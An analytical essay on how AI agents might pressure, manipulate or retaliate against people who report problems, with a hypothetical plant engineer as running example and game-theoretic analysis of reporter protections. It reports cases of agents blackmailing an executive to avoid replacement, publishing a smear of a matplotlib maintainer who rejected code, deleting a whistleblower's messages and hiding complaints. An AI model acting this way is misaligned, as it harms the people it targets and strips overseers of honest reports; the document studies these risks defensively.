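When the model pursued an outcome, the last three strategies fell by 0.93 points in total and the first two rose by 1.06. The rise was 114% of the fall, but this does not show displacement, because nobody had made fabrication any harder and some of the new instructions explicitly asked for more dependence. The model also had a different goal, which would be expected to change its mix of tactics.

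The instruction to respect autonomy came closer to blocking a means of influence, because it ruled out emotional influence. Use of all five strategies in the table fell, but use of some vaguer ones rose, including obfuscation and deliberate underperformance. The simulated users still showed more independent judgment than before, so any shift to other strategies was probably harmless. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference to how well users resisted.

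Yue and colleagues also found that no model flatly denied a fact or doubled down on a falsehood in any of the 13,000 main conversations. They suggest that safety training penalizes these open tactics and that models use subtler ones instead. That would be displacement if the subtler tactics had increased as the open ones declined. The study did not test the same models before their safety training, so its scores show only the current mix of tactics.

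A model's behaviour in one test of this kind also does little to predict its behaviour in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* ranked six frontier models by how much they manipulated others in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. A model that is honest with customers might therefore still mislead an engineer.

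In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) studied everyday use by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. They identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, defining scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Some of the systems had lied to their users. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and posted about.

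### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026). It replied to the closed request with a link to the post, according to software developer Simon Willison (2026).

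Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he refused the contribution because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners who wanted to learn. He was a gatekeeper applying a rule and had not reported any wrongdoing. The case is still relevant because the agent's post attacked the credibility of someone who had refused its contribution.

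The attack didn't get the code accepted, but it persuaded some of the public. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. An attack like this can work without convincing its target, so at the plant the agent would only need the manager to read its account of the engineer before hearing hers.

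The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in letting an agent fix scientific software. The operator claimed to have sent mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Read literally, one clause of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the post.

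A short file in plain English set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, but also to avoid being an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down was added. The combative tone may have come from the operator, the agent's own edits or both.

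Activity records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have sent a brief instruction during that time. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and these estimates rest partly on a statement that nobody can verify.

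The agent could instead have accepted the decision, asked for an exception or moved on to other projects, where it did continue to submit code. The refusal blocked a legitimate way to contribute, and better code would not have changed that. But nobody had just blocked a way to tamper, because outside contributors to matplotlib always need a maintainer to accept their code. This control left a person as the only obstacle, as the engineer might be at a plant with sealed records. To find out whether such controls encourage attacks on people, researchers would have to compare similar agents on projects with and without them.

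### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known test of coercion is a 2025 study for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. In its scenario, an agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The agent can threaten to reveal the affair unless he drops the plan. Models from several developers made this threat, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

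The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement. Lynch and colleagues deliberately forced a choice between harm and failure, and they acknowledged that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. Anthropic described a similar test when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but it had designed the test to leave only blackmail or accepting replacement.

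This fits the idea that an agent turns to coercion when it runs out of easier options. But the missing options were honest ones, and neither test compared agents that could tamper with a record to agents that couldn't. The executive was also an overseer, since he could replace the agent without waiting for anyone's report.

Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came largely from pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, rather than from what training rewarded. It also thinks later safety training failed to suppress the behavior. At the time, nearly all of that safety training used ordinary chat without tools. This complicates the argument that agents pressure people because they gain from it. If a model blackmails people because it learned to from text, it may do so whether or not anyone has hardened its logs.

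Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Its experiments suggest that explaining the reasons for good behavior in the training data mattered more than giving examples of it. Training a model on refusals in situations very similar to the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the values behind each refusal reduced it to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well.

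A score of zero on the blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on situations like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, an agent at the plant that was trained never to threaten the engineer may still act against her in other ways.

The run of perfect scores also begins with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often said during the blackmail tests that it was being tested. Willison quotes the model's system card (the safety report published with it), in which Anthropic withheld the full results for this reason, doubting that the model's behaviour in the tests represented what it would do in a real situation.

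*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of ethical reasoning in language models, repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. It reports no harmful action in 48 runs, though some blackmail responses hit a length limit mid-refusal. Zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and the study calls for harder and less public scenarios.

### Deleting the complaint

In Rivasseau's experiment, a chief executive orders an agent to delete an injured whistleblower's messages. Of the 16 models, 12 obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and seven obeyed every time. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the whistleblower in all ten of its runs.

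The results depend heavily on how obvious the crime is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted the messages in the main experiment, but in early trials it sometimes did when the evidence of harm was subtler, for example without the word "bleeding". GPT-4.1 always deleted them in the main experiment but refused when the story explicitly mentioned murder. Suppressing a report about a leaking valve would be a much less obvious crime than the one in any of these versions.

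*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* describes a milder case, in which an agent sorts 20 emails for a product manager. Under the agent's hidden instructions, messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, count against its performance. The researchers compared how often the agent wrongly archived or answered these messages itself with how often it did so for other messages the manager should have seen. For Claude, the two rates were the same in nearly every condition. When the instructions permitted manipulation, four of the other five models mishandled the messages that counted against them at a rate more than 25 percentage points higher.

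In both experiments, the agent could hide a report or write to people. Rivasseau's agent could message any employee, and the email agent could draft replies to the customers who had complained. But neither experiment blocked the agent from hiding reports to see whether it would write to people more. Rivasseau's agents could remove the evidence with a simple command, so they had no need to pressure anyone. If the firm had locked its archive, an agent might have refused the order, done nothing, or written to the whistleblower's absent colleague to say that the call for help was a mistake.

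## How can reporters be protected once the records are hardened?

With the sensor and logs sealed, the engineer's reports matter most for problems that no instrument measures, such as a corroded valve. Keeping those reports confidential may not be enough to protect her, because the manager's response can reveal that she was the source even if nobody leaks her name.

### How a response exposes the reporter

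Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse this problem as a game, which they later published as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). A *principal* wants to stop misconduct, an *agent* may gain from it, and a *monitor* sees what the agent does. At the plant, these are the manager, the AI agent and the engineer. The game has four steps:

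1. The principal commits to two probabilities, one of intervening after a report of misconduct and one of intervening without a report.
2. The agent, knowing both, decides whether to misbehave and how severely it will punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.
3. The monitor sees the agent's conduct, knows the threat, and reports or stays silent.
4. The principal intervenes or doesn't, and the agent carries out its threat if there was an intervention.

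The agent never sees the report. It sees only whether the principal intervened.

In the paper's numerical illustration, misconduct is worth 5 to the agent, and an intervention against it lowers the agent's payoff by 10. The monitor gains 4 from an intervention against misconduct if she reported the misconduct and 1 if she didn't. Each unit of harm the agent does to her lowers the agent's payoff by 20.

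Suppose the principal always intervenes after a report and never otherwise. If the monitor were sure to tell the truth, this would be ideal, because the agent would lose 10 to gain 5. But the agent can threaten the monitor with slightly more than 4 units of harm. Reporting would then leave her worse off than staying silent, so she doesn't report and the principal never intervenes. The agent keeps its 5 and never has to carry out the threat, no matter how much doing so would have hurt the agent itself. The principal receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

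### Intervening without a report

Overseers can protect monitors by sometimes intervening without a report. The agent can't tell these interventions from those prompted by a report, so it has to punish the monitor after some of them even though she stayed silent. This makes its threat harder to sustain.

Let σ₁ be the probability of intervention after a report and σ₀ the probability without one. When the agent has misbehaved and threatened harm r, the monitor reports if

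σ₁(4 − r) ≥ σ₀(1 − r).

To silence her, the agent therefore needs a threat of about (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1), where λ = σ₁/σ₀. If the principal acts on every report and on 1% of silences, λ is 100 and the threat must be about 4.03. When the principal intervenes, the agent loses 10 from the intervention and another 81 from carrying out the threat. If she stays silent, this happens only 1% of the time, so the average loss is about 0.9 and the agent still gains from misconduct.

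By the paper's formulas, the best policy in this example is to intervene after 50% of reports and 5.2% of silences. An agent that misbehaves and lets the monitor report it loses 10 half the time, or 5 on average. An agent that silences her needs a threat of 4.35, and it loses 87 if it carries the threat out. Adding the 10 from the intervention, it loses 97 in 5.2% of cases, which is also 5 on average. Either way, the expected loss cancels the gain from misconduct.

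This gives the monitor surprisingly little deniability. If the agent initially thought there was a 50% chance that she had reported, an intervention would raise its estimate to 91%. The policy works mainly because the agent loses a lot by punishing her and can no longer avoid that loss by frightening her into silence.

Ignoring half of all reports does little to help deter the agent here. A principal who acted on every report could deter the same agent by intervening after 5.4% of silences instead of 5.2%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that a government might prefer to act on every report so that nobody suspects it of protecting wrongdoers. However, at 5.4%, an agent that misbehaved anyway would still find it worthwhile to silence the monitor. The principal would have to intervene after 10.3% of silences to keep the monitor free to report such an agent.

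A change in British accounting oversight fits the theory. Until 2004, the regulator investigated companies' accounts only after a complaint, so a company under investigation could guess that its own auditor had complained. The regulator then began to investigate many companies without waiting for complaints. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this a suggestive anecdote, because accounting standards across Europe were changing at the same time.

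### What the interventions cost

Under the 50% policy, half of all true reports lead to no intervention, and 5.2% of the time the principal intervenes against an agent nobody has reported. At the plant, that would be 19 unprompted interventions a year. If each one stopped the line, at a loss of 10, the average loss would be 0.52 a day. Leaks that happen one day in 1,000, at a loss of 100 each, would average only 0.10 a day even if nobody ever reported them. Random interventions therefore have to cause little loss, such as a half-hour inspection of the valves, with a shutdown only if the inspector finds something.

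Unprompted inspections also have to leave an honest agent's score nearly unchanged. If the agent loses points whenever an inspector slows production, honest work becomes less rewarding, while an agent that already expects to be reported for misconduct has little more to lose. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that more frequent unprompted inspections can then increase misconduct. The company could avoid this by not deducting points for output lost to an inspection that finds no problem.

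A more serious difficulty for AI is that the remedy depends on how much the agent loses by retaliating. If it loses 2 per unit of harm to the monitor instead of 20, the best policy is to intervene after 22% of silences. If it loses nothing, it will always silence her, and the principal has to intervene half the time without any report. A language model can write a damaging email with very little effort, so random inspections would protect the engineer poorly unless the company also penalized retaliation, for example by correcting the agent whenever a record shows that it retaliated.

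The game also suggests how to interpret silence, which could mean either good conduct or successful threats. Suppose a company with many plants doubles both probabilities of intervention, which keeps their ratio the same. In the model, that ratio alone determines what monitors report about a given kind of conduct, so a change in reports means conduct has changed. If the share of plants with a report falls from 12% to 4%, agents at at least 8% of plants have stopped misbehaving. The company should first give engineers enough cover that some of them report problems, and only then intervene more often.

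### False complaints by design

The principal can add noise when recording reports, instead of ignoring some and inventing others. Boudreau and colleagues tested this in their survey of 2,245 Bangladeshi garment workers at two plants. When interviewers asked workers in the treatment group whether their supervisor had harassed them, the system changed about one in five "no" answers to "yes" and never changed a "yes". The interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew they could deny having complained.

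An older survey method asks respondents to roll a die in private and say yes on certain numbers, whatever the truth. A frightened respondent can ignore the die and say no. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder conclude from theory that such designs work no better than direct questions, but that automatically changing some answers after they are given does improve reporting.

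In Bangladesh, reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to about 6.6%, almost as steeply as reports of physical harassment. Confusion probably doesn't explain the rise. Only 8.8% of workers in the treatment group got either of two comprehension questions wrong, and counting all their answers as "no" left most of the effect. Greater trust in the interviewers doesn't explain it either, because when everyone then answered a direct question about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, the two groups reported it at similar rates.

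Two milder measures raised reporting less than deniability did. Among workers who didn't have to name their supervisor or production team, reports of physical harassment rose by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, and reports of other kinds of harassment hardly changed. Friendly conversation before the sensitive questions had no clear overall effect. The interviewers had promised everyone confidentiality, so the survey doesn't show that anonymity is useless.

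The noise is easy to subtract from a total. If the system changes 20% of noes, the true share of complaints is

(recorded share − 0.2) / 0.8.

The noise is much harder to remove from an individual case than from the totals. The survey with noise put physical harassment at 5.7%, which implies that about 24.6% of answers were recorded as complaints and that fewer than a quarter of those were real. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a training seminar or a closer review could be a fair response to such evidence, but dismissal would not. The company's managers received only aggregate results, so the experiment shows that deniability makes people more willing to report, but not that supervisors behave better or stop making threats.

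At the plant, a garbled yes could prompt an inspection but couldn't direct the inspector to the valve. A system can easily invent a yes, but a convincing account of a particular fault is harder to invent, so any detail the engineer adds would help distinguish her report from the false ones.

### Waiting for a second accuser

A manager who receives unreliable complaints may want two people to complain before doing anything drastic. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how this can fail when the punishment is severe. In its model, a potential offender can commit two offences, each with its own witness. A witness whose accusation doesn't lead to a conviction suffers retaliation, and some witnesses have private reasons to want the accused convicted or acquitted. The judge convicts if the probability that the accused committed at least one offence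 is high enough, say 95%.

If one accusation could bring a conviction, two would make it certain. If the punishment were severe enough, nobody would then offend, so the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation and would not convict. Because of this contradiction, the judge must convict only when both witnesses accuse. The offender therefore commits at most one offence, to avoid creating a second accuser.

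As a result, an honest witness who has seen an offence can infer that the other witness probably hasn't, so she is likely to accuse alone and suffer for it. A witness who has seen nothing can infer that the other is more likely to have a true accusation to make, so a false one is safer. As the punishment grows, the reports become almost worthless and the probability of an offence approaches the judge's threshold, 95% in this example. With a single witness, that probability would approach zero.

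These are limits in a model where everyone reasons perfectly, and no real workplace would reach them. The incentive to isolate a victim is more plausible, because if the manager will shut the agent down only after two engineers complain, the agent has a reason to pressure just one.

Many victims who look isolated in the Bangladesh survey probably have coworkers with similar experiences. In production teams where at least one worker reported physical harassment, the estimated chance of a second victim was 14%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that requiring several accusers would miss most cases. But those estimates use about seven surveyed workers per team, and the teams averaged 53. If 5.7% of workers in an average team suffered physical harassment, the team would have about three victims. A company that required several accusers would still miss these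 cases if the coworkers stayed silent.

Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each accusation separately. In their model, this makes reports highly informative and offences rare when the punishment is severe. But it can also produce verdicts that seem absurd. With a conviction threshold of 50%, someone with a 51% chance of having committed a single offence is convicted, while someone with a 49.5% chance of having committed each of two offences is acquitted, even if there is a 99% chance that they committed one of them.

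Another remedy is a milder punishment. Within a certain range, one accusation can be enough to convict, and offenders tend to commit both offences, so an honest witness can expect the other witness to make an accusation too. Fewer people offend, but each does more harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019), considers rewarding people who accuse alone, which offsets the retaliation but costs money and invites collusion. Keeping accusations secret unless both witnesses make one is less promising, because it removes the fear of retaliation but also lets people make false accusations without risk.

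The milder punishment is the easiest for the plant to adopt. Retiring a model that runs at dozens of plants is drastic, and a manager would understandably want several complaints first. But a single complaint could justify pausing the agent at one plant while someone reads its messages.

### How an AI agent differs from an abusive supervisor

An AI agent may be better at working out who reported it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot could pick out susceptible users by their favourite colour alone. If an anonymous report mentions a hiss beside a certain valve at 3 a.m., an agent that can read the rota may be able to identify the reporter without any other clue. The company could protect the reporter by delaying the report, rewriting it in neutral language or removing the time and place, but each change makes it harder for the manager to find the fault.

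The agent may also be harder to deter. The retaliation game assumes that an agent stops misbehaving once it expects to lose more than it gains. A finished model doesn't learn from a penalty at one plant unless somebody retrains it, though it may take a stated penalty into account when it plans. But Anthropic attributes much of the blackmail in its tests to text the models were trained on, which suggests that some harmful behaviour doesn't depend on weighing gains against losses. If the agent ignores consequences, inspecting 5.2% of the time would catch 5.2% of the problems that nobody reports but wouldn't deter it. The company would then have to choose the inspection rate based on what inspections find.

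An AI agent is easier to control than a human supervisor in one respect, because a supervisor can threaten a worker in a corridor with no witnesses, but the agent has to send its threat through some channel. If the company routes all the agent's messages to staff through a system that keeps copies the agent can't alter, the manager can discover a threat without the engineer's help. In the retaliation game, such a record could restore the cost of retaliation. If the prospect of correction raised that cost from 2 per unit of harm to 20, the required rate of unprompted interventions would fall from 22% to 5.2%. This works only for agents that respond to the prospect of correction, and only for channels the company controls, which exclude public blogs like the one an agent used to attack a matplotlib maintainer.

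### Choosing among the protections

Changing the agent's objective, or letting it report a conflict honestly, would weaken its reason to pressure anyone. If the reason remains, the company can protect the engineer from different kinds of pressure in different ways.

| Protection | Works best against | Where it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Coercion and personal attacks | Small teams, revealing details | Fewer details and follow-up questions |
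| Unprompted inspections or garbled reports | Coercion | Agents that can retaliate at almost no cost | Inspections where nothing is wrong |
| Separating the agent from reporters | Direct influence and threats | Public posts, intermediaries, messages to the manager | Lost warnings and explanations |
| Making an approach to a reporter a reportable event | Threats and smears in recorded channels | Persuasion that resembles normal work | False alarms, less privacy for staff |
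| Acting if either channel signals a problem | Any pressure over problems the sensor can detect | Problems only a person can notice | More false alarms |

Anonymity and deniability don't help if an agent has persuaded an engineer that the smell of a leak comes from a solvent, because she then has nothing to report. Anonymity can even help an agent trying to discredit a report, because the manager can't check whether an unnamed reporter was near the leak or has been right before.

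The company can address persuasion more directly by stopping the agent from messaging engineers and denying it access to the rota, staff email and personnel files. But the agent could then no longer warn an engineer that pressure is building in the pipe she is about to open, or explain a false alarm. A control-room operator could pass such messages on, though this would cause some delay and take up another person's time. The agent would also have a reason to mislead the operator, so fixed-format safety warnings are a better exception to the messaging ban than free text.

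Treating an approach as a reportable event keeps the channel open but requires a workable definition of an approach. Suppose the agent sends engineers 200 routine messages a day and a filter wrongly flags 1% of them, or 730 a year. If there were also ten real attempts at pressure that year and the filter caught them all, only 1.4% of its alarms would be genuine, and the manager would soon stop reading them. A narrower rule would cover only messages about a report the engineer has made, her employment or her private life. The agent has few legitimate reasons to raise these subjects with her, so a breach would be stronger evidence of pressure. The rule would miss a misleading remark about solvents made before she reported anything, and some engineers might ask fewer frank questions if they knew the company kept every conversation.

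The either-channel rule makes the engineer's silence less valuable to the agent, but the rule's cost depends on what the manager does when a signal arrives. The table below uses the earlier figures for leaks and false alarms at the plant. An inspection costs 0.5 and always finds a leak if there is one.

| Manager's policy | Average cost per day, without tampering or pressure |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0.100 |
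| Stop the line if both signal | 0.056 |
| Stop the line if either signals | 0.608 |
| Inspect if either signals, stop if there is a leak | 0.044 |

Stopping the line on any signal would mean 22 stops a year, nearly all of them unnecessary, and would cost the company six times as much as ignoring leaks altogether. Inspecting on any signal costs less than waiting for both, even if the agent never interferes. The either-channel rule therefore makes sense for this plant only if the first response is cheap. If an inspection cost 1 instead of 0.5, waiting for both signals would again be cheaper, as long as nobody suppressed either one.

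A sealed sensor can also protect the engineer by making an inspection weak evidence that she reported a leak. On a day with a leak, the sensor leads to an inspection 90% of the time even if she says nothing, and her report raises that to 100%. The ratio of these two probabilities is only 1.1, far below the 9.7 at which threats become worthwhile for the agent in the retaliation game.

This cover disappears if the agent can see that no alarm went off before the inspector arrived. Hiding the alarms from the agent would preserve the cover, but an agent that runs the pumps may need them to respond to a leak. No sensor monitors the corroded valve, so there is no cover for anyone who reports it, and the company should concentrate its unprompted inspections there.
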